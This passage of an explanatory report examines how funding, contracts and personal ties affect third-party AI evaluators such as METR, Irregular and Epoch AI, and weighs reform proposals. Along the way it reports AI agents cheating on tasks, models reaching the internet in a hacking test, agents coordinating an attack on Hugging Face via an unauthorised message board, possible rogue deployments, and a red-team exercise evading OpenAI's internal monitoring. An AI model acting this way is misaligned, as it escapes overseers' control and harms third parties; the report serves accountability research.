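OpenAI asked Irregular to assess how well GPT-5 could carry out cyberattacks. The firm used its own set of challenges, in which the model had to evade detection, break into networks and find software vulnerabilities, and it combined scores with expert judgement. METR examined whether the model might escape human control by automating AI research, by copying itself and surviving on its own ("rogue replication"), or by sabotaging the people in charge of it. METR concluded that further incremental development of similar models was unlikely to create danger through the first two routes. Because the two evaluations covered different risks, a finding by Irregular that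 GPT-5 was excellent at hacking would not have contradicted METR's conclusion.

METR also checked whether its scores for GPT-5 were believable. According to its *Progress Report* (2025), METR used AI to review the model's reasoning. The review found many cases of cheating on the tasks, but suggested that GPT-5 was unlikely to be hiding its abilities on purpose. OpenAI's answers to a checklist made METR more confident that the results were not misleading. METR took no fee for this work, but relied partly on what OpenAI told it.

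The two organisations again measured different things when they tested GPT-5.6 Sol in 2026, and their results cannot be converted into each other. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that Sol was slightly stronger at attacks than GPT-5.5, solving 19 of 197 challenges in one suite and 7 of 11 long scenarios in another. METR (2026) tried to estimate the length of software task that Sol could complete, and warned that the figure depended heavily on how it handled the results.

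METR and Irregular both needed OpenAI's approval to publish their pre-release work on GPT-5. OpenAI wrote the summary of their findings, let them check it for accuracy and had the final say over what went into the system card. METR's report on Sol opens with a note that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve the post. The note is useful to readers, but METR refused payment and still needed OpenAI's approval.

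The testers' work came closest to overlapping in cybersecurity, where Irregular and the British and American government institutes all tested GPT-5. The three did not all run the same challenges on the same checkpoint, so readers cannot directly compare the commercial firm's result with those of the two public bodies.

### FrontierMath and its undisclosed funder

FrontierMath is a clearer case of money affecting what readers learned. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, announced this set of very hard mathematics problems in November 2024. The problems were new and unpublished so that models could not have learned the answers in training. Models such as GPT-4 solved less than 2% of them. In December, OpenAI announced that its new model o3 had scored 25.2%.

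Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI funded FrontierMath, commissioned and owned its 300 core problems, and had access to the problems and solutions, except for a small set held back. Epoch needed OpenAI's permission to disclose its involvement. Epoch asked before the benchmark was announced in November, but got permission only ahead of the o3 announcement. It then thanked OpenAI in a new version of its paper, but still did not explain who owned the problems or who could see the solutions.

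More about OpenAI's role in FrontierMath came out after an Epoch contractor complained in *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong. More than 60 mathematicians had helped write the problems, and The Decoder reported the post's claim that they had not known OpenAI was involved. Epoch's contract does not excuse that silence, because it allowed Epoch to tell contributors that an AI company was the sponsor. Fortune (2025) reported that Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, apologised.

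None of this shows that OpenAI trained o3 on the problems or that the score was wrong. But when OpenAI announced a record result, the public didn't know that it owned the test and held most of the answers, so readers couldn't discount the score for that reason. The funding agreement also kept the funder's name from the public. This is stronger evidence about how contracts limit disclosure than about dishonest testing.

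Epoch could still test any company's models on the problems and publish the results. It could not give the problems to anyone else without OpenAI's written permission, so OpenAI's competitors could not study them in the same way. Epoch also set aside 50 problems for which OpenAI would receive the questions but not the solutions. This is a useful check, but it would reveal only a large unfair advantage, because a model whose true success rate is 25% would usually score between about 13% and 37% on a sample of 50.

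### Private variants on Chatbot Arena

LMArena runs Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard. A visitor types in a request, reads answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. A statistical method, the Bradley-Terry model, then turns the votes into scores that account for the strength of each model's opponents.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that developers could enter several unreleased variants on Arena's leaderboard at once and leave most of the scores unpublished. Between January and March 2025, the researchers traced 27 private variants to Meta, which was about to release Llama 4, and 10 to Google. Meta's total rose to 43 with the separate leaderboard for models that handle images. Several of the researchers disclose that they worked for Cohere, a developer that competes on the leaderboard. They began the study after noticing that Arena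 seemed to be showing a Cohere model to voters less often than its rivals.

#### The advantage of picking the best of 27

Even if all 27 variants are equally good, each measured score will differ from the true one by chance, because different voters judge each variant on different requests. The standard error is the typical size of that difference. A single variant has about a 2.3% chance of scoring two or more standard errors too high. The chance that at least one of the 27 does so is 1 − 0.9772^27, or about 46%.

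If Φ(x) is the chance that one variant's error is less than x standard errors, the chance that the highest of 27 errors is less than x is Φ(x)^27. That highest error averages about 2.0 standard errors. A developer that tests 27 variants and publishes only the best score therefore raises its reported score by about two standard errors, on average, without improving any of them.

The table gives the average gain for other numbers of variants. The two right-hand columns show that gain in Arena points, using a standard error of 11 points in the first, roughly that of Singh and colleagues' own entries, and 5 points in the second, which a model with more votes might have.

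| Equally good variants | Gain in standard errors | Gain if one standard error is 11 points | Gain if it is 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 | 3 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 17 | 8 |
| 27 | 2.0 | 22 | 10 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 25 | 11 |

#### The operators' reply

The main technical dispute was over the size of the gain. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* estimates it at around 11 points after 50 variants and 3,000 votes, the same as the bottom right-hand figure in the table. Singh and colleagues' simulation gives a much larger effect, although their text puts it at about 100 points for 10 variants in one place and about 50 points for 20 in another. A technical note from the operators, *Feedback on Figure 7*, objects that the simulation's result depends entirely on the spread of scores Singh and colleagues chose. It also says they confused luck with real differences between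 variants. The operators argue that the benchmark is working as intended if a developer tries several different models and releases the best.

LMArena's operators have the stronger calculation of how much luck alone can raise a score. But Singh and colleagues also ran an experiment on the real leaderboard, entering two identical copies of one Cohere model. The copies scored 1069 and 1052, and four other models ranked between them. LMArena replied that the margins of error overlap, so the difference is ordinary noise. That is true, but a developer allowed to enter many variants and publish one can benefit from this noise by choosing the luckiest. The researchers also entered two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1097 and 1059. That gap is harder to attribute to chance, and the operators could fairly say that testing both helped identify the better version.

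LMArena denied favouring large companies. It said that it had published its testing policy in March 2024 and that any developer could enter as many variants as LMArena had capacity to test. It also said that it publishes a score only for the model a developer releases, and that new votes soon correct a score that was high by luck. That correction is a good defence of a score that has been on the leaderboard for months, but it is less help to someone reading a launch announcement, which quotes the score on that day. The programmer Simon Willison was disappointed that LMArena's first reply did not address the unpublished scores, which he thought gave developers a reason to game the system and hid useful information about their other models. LMArena later promised that if a developer had tested more than 10 variants in parallel, scores would be labelled "provisional" until 2,000 new votes had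 come in.

Meta entered Arena's leaderboard with an experimental version of Llama 4 customised to appeal to human voters. Arena said in a statement, which Willison (2025) reproduced, that Meta should have made this clearer, and it added the publicly downloadable version.

The dispute was about selection, not fees, but the same arithmetic applies to commissioned safety tests. Suppose a developer orders 27 tests of equally robust checkpoints, each with 400 independent attacks and a true attack success rate of 5%. The standard error is about 1.1 percentage points, so the lowest of the 27 results will average a little under 3%. A system card that quoted only that result would understate the risk, even if every tester were honest and competent. The error would also remain uncorrected, because a system card doesn't collect new votes.

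### Scale AI's results on cyber misuse

A testing firm can also be selective when it publishes results to attract business. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) describes how Scale AI ran 1,849 prompts against six models in September. The human-written prompts cover eight kinds of attacker capability and 20 tactics for getting a model to cooperate. An AI judge counted an answer as a violation if it was offensive in purpose and specific enough to act on.

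The worst performer, an open-weight model, gave a violating answer to 44% of the prompts. Every closed frontier model stayed below 16%, and the best two stayed below 1%. Scale's article doesn't name the six models or say whether any of their developers are clients. It does say that Scale does this work for "frontier labs", so some of the closed models may well belong to customers. Readers also can't tell whether any of the models came from Meta, which owns part of Scale.

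Leaving out the names prevents Scale from promoting one client over another. It also makes the results nearly useless to a buyer, for whom the difference between 1% and 16% among closed models (about 18 violations versus nearly 300) would matter most. The comparison between the two groups makes the closed developers look better, and they are the likelier customers for this kind of testing. The pattern is believable, since closed developers can enforce filters around their models and open-weight developers cannot. But no one can repeat the comparison without knowing which models to test.

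The figures also measure less than the article recommends. Oathout and colleagues advise testing a model as a coding agent that writes and runs programs, because attackers would use it that way, and scoring whole conversations, because attackers split a job into harmless-looking pieces. All 1,849 prompts were single messages, so a model could refuse nearly all of them and still help an attacker who spread a job over several messages.

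### Tests that reached the public internet

At least one of the 2026 incidents in which AI models got out of a cybersecurity exercise involved a commercial tester, Irregular. OpenAI disclosed that Irregular's hacking challenges were supposed to be cut off from the internet, but a misconfiguration in the testing environment let the models reach it. OpenAI lists this as an incident, although reaching the internet is not the same as breaking into a computer on it. Another incident involved the UK AI Security Institute, which had deliberately left internet access on so that the models could look for their own tools.

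In this case, OpenAI disclosed a mistake in the test and named the testing firm, Irregular, whereas the earlier concern was that a developer might hide its tester's findings. OpenAI had a reason to disclose it, because a fault in the testing environment is a less alarming explanation than a fault in the model. That explanation may well be correct, but both companies had an interest in the answer, so someone who worked for neither would need to judge how much to blame on the environment and how much on the model. The UK institute published its own account of its incident, so readers can at least compare two versions of that one.

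In a separate incident, OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face on their own during safety testing, according to Axios. Its report does not name any outside firm as running the test.

Clients' budgets may also push paid testers towards riskier methods. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios that his firm had been asked to build a harder version of a popular hacking benchmark using serious, unpublished vulnerabilities. Canal said that to do this responsibly, EquiStamp would have to buy information about the vulnerabilities for $50,000 to $100,000 each, bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. One frontier developer, which Axios does not name, dismissed the concern and told him that its model could search for new vulnerabilities on the open internet.

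## Nonprofits that refuse developers' money

METR, the best-known evaluator that refuses developers' fees, is a nonprofit that studies whether the developers of advanced AI agents are on track to lose control of them. It began inside the Alignment Research Center, which Paul Christiano founded, and separated in December 2023, according to METR's *Updates*.

### What METR and Transluce refuse and accept

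METR says it has accepted no funding from AI companies. It relies mainly on donations and declines any that a frontier developer's employee makes or directs. Without the ban on directed donations, an employee could ask a charitable fund to send the money, and only the fund's name would appear on the gift.

METR's rule used to be looser. In an earlier fundraising appeal, METR was open to donations from developers' employees as long as they weren't senior decision-makers and supplied less than half of its funding. Under that rule, METR could have received 49% of its income from people whose pay and shares depended on the companies it assessed. It admitted in the same appeal that it was "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives". The current ban, as worded in METR's *Why donate?*, covers employees but doesn't mention investors in a developer or former employees who still own shares.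 METR's full conflict-of-interest policy may cover them.

METR does accept free use of models. Developers charge for use by the token, a piece of text about the length of a short word, and METR receives "significant free tokens" for evaluations, research and engineering. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have all supplied access and tokens. Several developers continued the free access when METR wasn't testing anything for them, so part of it is a general research subsidy. OpenAI counts subsidised use of its models as compensation, so by its definition METR receives some compensation.

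METR's first large institutional grant came through the Audacious Project, a funding initiative housed at TED. Its other supporters include the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation, Schmidt Sciences, individuals from the trading firm Jane Street, pooled funds such as Longview Philanthropy's, and the UK AI Security Institute. In August 2026 METR announced that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months.

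A small part of METR's income comes from a contract with the European AI Office, which enforces the European Union's rules for general-purpose models. METR advises the office on how to assess the risk that people lose control of AI. The office therefore regulates the companies that let METR see their internal systems, and those companies might worry about what METR passes on. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality, from public to siloed within the organisation, which limit what each employee knows. The levels apply to developers' secrets and also to METR's own funding and relationships with developers, so outsiders may not see all of its ties.

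Transluce, another nonprofit, has an Independence and Transparency Policy and says that it and its staff are accepting no payment from OpenAI "for this pilot", the six-week embedded assessment that starts this month. Including the staff is sensible, since a developer could otherwise pay an assessor's researchers as private consultants. But the statement is narrower than METR's, which covers everything METR has done, and it doesn't commit Transluce to refusing payment for later assignments.

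### Nonprofits that charge developers

A nonprofit has no owners to receive its profits, but it can sell services. Apollo Research generally asked for a market price while it was still a nonprofit project, and Epoch AI took money from OpenAI to build FrontierMath.

Other nonprofits describe their income without saying what money they would refuse. In *We are committed to transparency*, the research group FAR.AI writes that it relies on philanthropic funding to protect its independence. But a group that relies on donors could still charge a developer for red-teaming. A company can also work unpaid, as Goodfire may be doing at OpenAI. Readers therefore need to check whether the developer paid for each assignment, whatever the evaluator's legal form.

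The table sets the two nonprofits beside three commercial firms.

| | METR | Transluce | Apollo Research | Irregular | Gray Swan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers' fees | Refuses them | None for its OpenAI pilot | Generally charges a market price | Developers hire it | Sells tests to developers |
| Free access or equipment | Substantial free tokens | Computing, devices and workspace from OpenAI | Access to OpenAI's systems for its pilot | Access for each test | Access for private tests |
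| Developer's say over publication | OpenAI approved its reports on GPT-5 and GPT-5.6 Sol; redactions in its embedded work | OpenAI can request redactions; no results on internal-only models | OpenAI reviewed earlier work; redactions in its embedded work | OpenAI approved its GPT-5 report | Depends on the contract |
| Main funders | Donors, with small public contract income | Nonprofit, with its funders not named in the pilot's terms | Venture investors and philanthropy | Venture investors | Venture investors |
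| Notable ties | A lead investigator is married to an OpenAI Foundation director | A METR board member was a founding adviser | Keeps staff with a financial interest in a developer off its evaluations | Has written research with Anthropic | A co-founder is an OpenAI Foundation director |
| An adverse finding made public | Gaps in the monitoring of agents at OpenAI and Anthropic | Pilot report still to come | Advised against deploying an early Claude Opus 4 | GPT-6 Astra could threaten real systems | A 57% success rate in coding attacks on Claude Fable 5.1 |

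The commercial firms have all reported faults in a client's model. Irregular did so in the summer of 2026 even though its own testing environment was involved. According to a letter from Representative Casar's office, Irregular identified the incident in which OpenAI's models reached the internet during its tests. The nonprofits' advantage is more likely to lie in which subjects they can report on than in whether they report faults at all.

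### METR's reviews of OpenAI and Anthropic in October 2026

Developers increasingly use AI agents for their own work and monitor them for misbehavior. On 22 October, METR published the results of an attempt to evade OpenAI's monitoring system. One METR employee and one from Redwood Research, a nonprofit AI safety group, spent three weeks on the attempt. *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that this pilot exercise found several new vulnerabilities. An agent could have avoided the monitoring in several ways, and OpenAI wasn't monitoring its reinforcement learning runs when the testing began. OpenAI has since extended monitoring to those runs for its most capable models.

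METR had done the same kind of work at Anthropic. In March, it reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's monitoring and security systems and had found several new vulnerabilities. The two exercises differed in scope, so their results can't be used to rank the companies, but they make it harder to argue that METR is lenient with one of them.

Two days before the OpenAI report, METR published a review of a section of Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic had argued that its models posed a low risk of causing catastrophic harm through misalignment, meaning that they pursue aims their developers didn't intend. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do such harm. It attributed little of the low risk to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training, and it judged the report far from adequate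 for confidently ruling misalignment out. Anthropic left some examples out of the public version, but METR was able to say that they made it think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

#### Could a paid firm have published the same?

A commercial security firm could have done the work on OpenAI's monitoring, and OpenAI would have had good reason to pay for a list of ways round its defences. Publishing the list would have been harder, because a firm working under the supplier clauses that OpenAI released in 2025 would have needed written approval. But METR also needed written approval for its June report on GPT-5.6 Sol. The publication terms matter more here than the fee. A paid firm with good enough terms could have published the same report, particularly since OpenAI could respond by pointing to what it had fixed.

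The Anthropic review would have been harder for a paid firm to write. METR judged Anthropic's own argument that its models were safe and found much of the support for it weak. The nearest commercial example is Apollo's advice against deploying an early Claude Opus 4. Anthropic could respond to that advice by retraining the model before release, but it had no similarly easy response to METR's criticism of its evidence.

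METR has no contract to lose, although it still depends on developers for access. Its October reviews are good evidence that an unpaid evaluator will risk annoying a developer, but weaker evidence that a paid one would have held back.

### Access at the developer's discretion

METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack shows how much control a developer can have over an investigation without paying the investigators. OpenAI's agents had used an unauthorised message board to coordinate the attack over several days in July. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood worked at OpenAI's offices for six days in total, studying events between 26 June and 13 July.

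*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* describes an investigation originally planned for two days. A commenter on the forum LessWrong found the limits on the investigation surprising, but quoted METR's explanation that OpenAI had twice invited the team back to see more data and run more experiments after earlier drafts had gaps. OpenAI deserves credit for inviting the team back, but it could have chosen not to, and METR would then have had to publish with the gaps or not publish.

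On 9 September, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) asked OpenAI why it had supplied data for only a limited period and whether it had denied the investigators anything they requested. The office also asked whether the investigators had seen the agents' prompts and coordination logs for the whole operation.

METR had partly anticipated such questions by stating at the top of its report that, except where noted, OpenAI "redacted no additional information that was important to our conclusions". Any evaluator could include such a statement. But it covers only what METR saw and OpenAI then removed, not records that OpenAI never showed METR.

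Free tokens create a smaller dependence. Adan and colleagues say an evaluator controls a philanthropic grant for as long as the funding lasts, but they count credits as only partial control because the provider can withdraw them at its discretion. In the twelve African evaluation projects they studied, teams that designed a test but didn't control what it ran on never had more than partial independence. METR has far more money than those projects and could presumably buy many of the tokens it now gets free, which would make it less dependent on developers for research on public models. It couldn't buy access to an internal model, because developers don't sell it.

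### Dependence on donors

METR lists more than a dozen funders but not the amounts they gave, so a reader can't tell whether it could survive losing the largest. The 2026 study of 75 system cards found that evaluators' funding was unusually concentrated. One of METR's funders, the UK AI Security Institute, also tests frontier models itself. If METR and the institute agree about a model, their agreement is a little less reassuring than agreement between two organisations with no financial connection.

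Donors may have preferences too. Someone who funds research on loss of control over AI probably already worries about it, and METR states in its account of its mission that humanity could lose control of such systems. Alarming results could help an evaluator with such donors raise money.

METR's published work doesn't consistently favour alarming conclusions. Its conclusions about GPT-5 and its best guess about Anthropic's models were fairly reassuring. METR also ran a randomised trial which found that experienced open-source programmers systematically overestimated how much AI tools helped them, a result that does little to support alarm about AI. But in a report with four developers, METR concluded that AI agents inside those companies plausibly had both the ability and the motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission (summarised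 in METR's progress report for March to June 2026). Donors' interests are more likely to affect which questions METR studies than what it finds. METR studies loss of control, so someone worried about fraud or children's safety would need another evaluator.

### Personal ties and the criticism of METR

By September 2026, METR had become prominent enough through its investigation of OpenAI to attract political criticism. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi 2026, Axios) reports that some White House officials and AI executives considered existing safety and benchmarking groups too close to the leading AI companies. Critics singled out individuals at METR for their ties to these companies and to effective altruism, a movement that seeks to do the most good and has long treated AI as a serious danger.

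Curi gives two examples. One of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack is married to Christiano, who had just joined the OpenAI Foundation's board, and an Anthropic employee had recently left for METR. METR had already said it doesn't take money from frontier developers, and a spokesperson added that Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended. AI companies and safety officials told Axios that the research community has always been small and that people from the developers are well suited to evaluating models.

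The point about dates is a good defence of the August report, unless Christiano was already discussing the appointment during the investigation, and there is no public sign that he was. It is a weaker defence of METR's later work, because METR published its test of OpenAI's monitoring in October, after Christiano had joined OpenAI's safety committee, and its embedded assessment later still. METR promises to reduce conflicts of interest where it can and to disclose the rest in its assessments, so readers should expect METR to state in each report on OpenAI whether the investigator took part. A clear statement would be even more useful because Christiano had a role in METR's origins.

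METR's refusal of developers' money doesn't address the other criticisms, which aren't about funding. A researcher who leaves Anthropic for METR or a commercial firm brings knowledge that few outsiders have, but also has friends at Anthropic and perhaps owns shares in it. The researcher may be too lenient with former colleagues, or may have left because of a disagreement with them.

The charge about effective altruism is harder to assess. It suggests that METR would exaggerate dangers, while the charge about personal ties suggests that it would play them down. The two biases can't both explain the same finding, though a group could be alarmed about AI in general and forgiving towards the companies where its friends work. Checking for either bias requires reading the reports, and a reader can use a list of the investigators' acquaintances to decide where to look.

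### The dismissed OpenAI researchers

An outside evaluator depends on the developer's employees to explain what it is examining. At the start of October 2026, news broke that OpenAI had fired Korbak, METR's technical contact, along with Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* quotes the company's statement that they had mishandled sensitive information "outside established company procedures". Korbak and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's own investigation of the Hugging Face attack.

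*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports both sides' accounts of the dismissals. Korbak wrote that OpenAI had told him, in conversation but never in writing, that he "was fired because of the way I communicated with METR". He added that talking to METR was his job. OpenAI told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct and clear violations of its rules on handling information. It didn't disclose specific reasons or link the dismissals to METR or the attack.

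Wang said OpenAI's stated reason for firing her was that she had accessed an executive's email. She said the company had given her that access for recruiting, and its IT staff hadn't acted on her request to remove it. Balesni believed OpenAI had fired all three for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests. According to the letter they published together on 8 October, he had removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quotes OpenAI's reply that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out."

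The available facts don't settle who is right. OpenAI could have good reasons for keeping details of a personnel case private, and an employee can break a confidentiality rule while helping an outside evaluator. But unless OpenAI explains which conversations with METR were acceptable, other employees have to guess. The safest choice for them is to say less, so an evaluator learns less even if its formal access hasn't changed. The researchers' letter says current employees had become afraid to speak up.

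The letter also expressed concern that OpenAI might use the dismissals to justify ending METR's work or giving outside auditors much narrower access. OpenAI didn't end METR's work. METR published its monitoring report two weeks later and got an embedded assignment in November, although critics thought the access in that programme was too narrow. The publicity may have helped METR, since dropping it soon after the letter would have seemed to confirm the concern. A commercial firm whose contact lost his job in this way would have faced the same difficulty and also had a contract to protect.

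### The price of refusing payment

METR competes for staff with the developers whose fees it refuses. In its earlier fundraising appeal, METR said that developers' arguments about the safety of their models increasingly depend on details of how they trained the models and built the safeguards. Judging those arguments takes people who follow the latest safety research closely, and such people could usually work for a developer instead. METR said hiring was the main limit on publishing more and better research, and that its fundraising constrained recruiting to some degree because AI companies' pay was rising so fast.

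METR's *Careers* page now advertises base salaries competitive with those of the top AI companies. But as a nonprofit, METR has no shares to offer, and at a fast-growing developer these can be worth more than the salary. Anyone who joins METR from such a company may be giving up a lot of money.

METR lists 27 technical staff. Assuming each costs $1 million a year in pay and overheads, the total would be $27 million a year, and $71 million would last about two years and eight months with no growth. At $2 million each, it would last about 16 months. METR's actual costs may be quite different. Donors can also take months to decide on a grant.

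METR's $71 million falls between Gray Swan's latest venture round and Irregular's, so refusing developers' fees hasn't made it poor by comparison. But METR is well known, and a new nonprofit with the same rule might struggle to hire its first ten people.

The ban on employees' donations also rules out a potential source of funding. Staff at frontier developers are among the people most likely to be both rich and worried about AI, and METR once allowed them to supply up to half of its money.

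METR must also protect developers' secrets at its own expense, because it can't charge developers for improving its security. In 2026, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models on METR's account and later probed its public systems for weaknesses. METR believes they obtained no sensitive information. A developer deciding whether to let METR see an unreleased model will want that security to be strong.

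A fee would also link the supply of testing to demand. When developers want twice as many tests, a commercial firm can raise its prices and hire more people, but a nonprofit has to persuade donors to pay for the extra work. Those donors cover a cost that the developer created and could easily afford. A foundation that pays to examine OpenAI's monitoring has less to spend on problems that no company has the means or the motive to pay for.

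## Rules that would separate the payer from the finding

Developers can afford outside testing, so several proposals would keep them paying but take away their choice of tester or their control over the report. Others would still let developers choose their testers but try to limit any one client's influence over a testing firm.

### AEF-1, the evaluators' own standard

In 2025, members of the AI Evaluator Forum wrote AEF-1, a standard that sets minimum operating conditions for outside evaluations. SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks, helped write it and has published an account of how it meets the conditions.

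An evaluator needs enough technical access and resources to answer the question it is studying. SecureBio asks for a version of the model without safety filters and one close to release, and it says in its report if the access was inadequate. The evaluator chooses its methods and controls the analysis and the writing. The developer sees the report before publication and can point out confidential business information, but it can't remove a result for being unfavourable. SecureBio also tells readers whether any redaction materially affects its conclusions.

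SecureBio doesn't treat a fee as a breach of these conditions. It asks some companies to cover the cost of an assessment, takes nothing from others, and discloses the arrangement in every public report. Payment never depends on the result. Kalkar and colleagues cite guidance from the standard that people should not evaluate a company if they or their immediate family directly own shares in it. This excludes people with a reason to go easy on the company but, as described, would not exclude someone with shares in a competitor, who might gain from a damaging report.

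AEF-1 mainly protects the wording of a report and makes it harder to hide a result. The developer still picks the evaluator, and a developer that dislikes the conditions can hire a firm that hasn't adopted them. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose standard terms of engagement for all auditors. If every auditor had the same publication rights, a developer could no longer look for one that would let it veto publication, though it could still look for a lenient one.

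### Disclosure, income limits and waiting periods

Brundage and colleagues would also require auditors to disclose their financial relationships. A reader who knows that the developer paid for a test can treat a reassuring result with more caution. A useful disclosure would give the share of the evaluator's income that comes from the developer, because "the evaluator received a fee" is equally true whether that share is 1% or 60%.

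Even full disclosure leaves the incentive in place, and readers still can't tell how far to discount the result. Indian credit rating agencies favoured companies that bought their other services, even though the agencies had to disclose those sales. The disclosures did let researchers find the pattern.

In *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, Koivula and Tlaie (2025) warn that an assessor may come to rely too heavily on regular contracts from a single company. A cap on the share of income an assessor can earn from one client would give it less to lose by displeasing that client, though the client could still replace it.

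One rule would ban evaluators from selling other services to the developers they test, so that a developer could not reward a lenient test with a larger contract for something else. Irregular, for example, could test a developer's defences or advise on them, but not both. The developer would still pay for the test, and it would lose advice from people who know its weaknesses well.

Brundage and colleagues want cooling-off periods in both directions, which would also cover a tester who has just left the developer and may be assessing former colleagues' work. Koivula and Tlaie add that people who leave AI companies often can't sell their shares for some time, so a new assessor may still own part of a former employer.

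*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* also recommends cooling-off clauses, but to protect developers' intellectual property. A clause for that purpose would keep evaluators from going to work for a developer's rivals, while a clause to prevent leniency would have to keep them from going to work for the developer they have just assessed.

### A guaranteed right to publish

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* has the most detailed proposal on publication. Evaluators would publish at least once a quarter, including their evidence, the limits of the assessment and any recommendations that the developer had not yet addressed. The developer could redact sensitive information under a narrow rule, but the evaluator would keep editorial control and say whether the redactions mattered. OpenAI's current terms give some embedded assessors part of this protection.

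With a fixed timetable, outsiders would know when a report was due and could ask why it hadn't appeared. The developer would also have to publish its plans for acting on the recommendations. Serious or unresolved concerns would go to its board or another oversight body, and eventually to a government body if those failed to act.

These rights deal with withheld findings and largely with softened wording, but they don't stop a developer from replacing an evaluator whose reports it dislikes. Refusing payment doesn't guarantee publication either. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* describes a test of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite by AVERI, an auditing institute led by Miles Brundage. Encrypted hardware kept the test questions from Google and the model's weights from AVERI. AVERI took no compensation, and its general policy is to refuse cash from frontier developers and their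 executives but accept credits for using their models. Google received a confidential report. Keeping the score from the public was reasonable for a trial of the method, but it means readers don't know how the model performed.

### A common fund

Koivula and Tlaie propose an AI Assessment Fund that would choose and pay the assessors. Leading developers would each contribute a fixed share of their capital spending on general-purpose AI, perhaps 0.05%. For companies spending $19 billion to $100 billion, that is roughly $10 million to $50 million each. Assessors assigned to one company would rotate after a set period.

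If developers don't choose their evaluator, they can't hire the honest firm with the mildest judgement, which is the tactic outsiders find hardest to detect. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the Frontier Model Forum bring the founding members together and supply the first money, and that an independent nonprofit run the fund. But contributions would be voluntary, so developers unhappy with the reports could stop paying. They might also press for lenient eligibility rules, since the plan gives industry a say in those.

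Kalkar and colleagues would make contributions to the fund compulsory by law. Evaluators would bid for work by submitting a test plan, and a committee would check their competence and security before comparing prices. The developer could object to an evaluator's documented conflict of interest or lack of qualifications, but it couldn't choose the replacement. The fund would pay the evaluator for reaching agreed milestones, such as delivering the evidence, regardless of the findings.

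Part of the money would go into a reserve for repeating tests, investigating incidents and checking whether fixes had worked. Neither the companies paying into the fund nor the original evaluator could veto this work. The Gujarat trial also combined central payment with repeat checks.

Compulsory fees already fund oversight in other fields. American companies fund the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees their auditors, and drug companies pay towards the government's review of new medicines. Meta's Oversight Board, which hears appeals about what the company removes from its platforms, is a weaker precedent. Meta put an initial $130 million into an irrevocable trust for the board, but the board relies on Meta to add more.

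A regulator could also assign evaluators without a pool. Brundage has suggested a rule under which "auditees can pay but not select", according to MINT Research. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority can already appoint an expert to review a financial firm and make the firm pay. Under such a rule, the evaluator would know where the money came from, but the developer couldn't offer or refuse the next appointment.

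Under any of these arrangements, the developer still controls the model and its records. Kalkar and colleagues would let an arbitrator make binding decisions about access. They would also let an evaluator report that it had too little evidence to reach a conclusion, so a developer couldn't pass by withholding what the evaluator needed.

### Licensed verification organisations

Several American proposals rely on independent verification organisations, or IVOs, expert bodies licensed to check whether AI systems meet set criteria. In September 2026 California passed SB 813, the first state framework for designating them. An organisation must show expertise, independence and documented methods to be designated, but developers don't have to hire one. Connecticut has a pilot programme for up to five IVOs, and a company that passes may be able to use the result as evidence in civil cases. As introduced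 in Congress in July, the FRONTIER AI Act would require the largest developers to have a licensed IVO assess them every six months, but it has not become law.

A licence can exclude firms that lack skill or have obvious conflicts of interest, but it doesn't solve the problem of selection if developers can choose and pay the licensed firm they prefer. Kalkar and colleagues point out that the government had designated the credit rating agencies that banks shopped among before the 2008 crisis. Connecticut's approach could even increase the pressure on evaluators, because a pass would be worth more to the developer.

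An evaluator that could lose its licence for poor work would have more reason to resist that pressure. Brundage and colleagues recommend a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" with the power to revoke accreditation. A federal discussion draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would protect licensed IVOs from lawsuits except over willful misconduct. This would weaken one existing deterrent, though it might attract more firms.

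Kalkar and three colleagues support the idea of IVOs but criticise the current designs because most concentrate on frontier models and catastrophic risks. Such designs could produce evaluators who answer developers' questions well but cannot tell a school or an employer whether a system suits its purpose. Kalkar and colleagues would limit each finding to a particular version and use of a system. All four are affiliated with the Independent AI Evaluation Foundation, and a wider remit for evaluators would probably mean more work for groups like it, but schools and employers do need evidence about whether systems suit their purposes.

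They also warn that many of the supporting institutions don't exist yet. No established body certifies AI evaluators, and the fund administrator they propose would have to be created. They cite a survey by Smith, McKenzie and Jones in which respondents thought IVOs combined with other mechanisms would catch real harms at least as well as IVOs alone. They borrow a phrase from the same work to say that an IVO that saw only what the company chose to show it would be "reviewing assertions with a stamp on them".

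### Illinois SB 315

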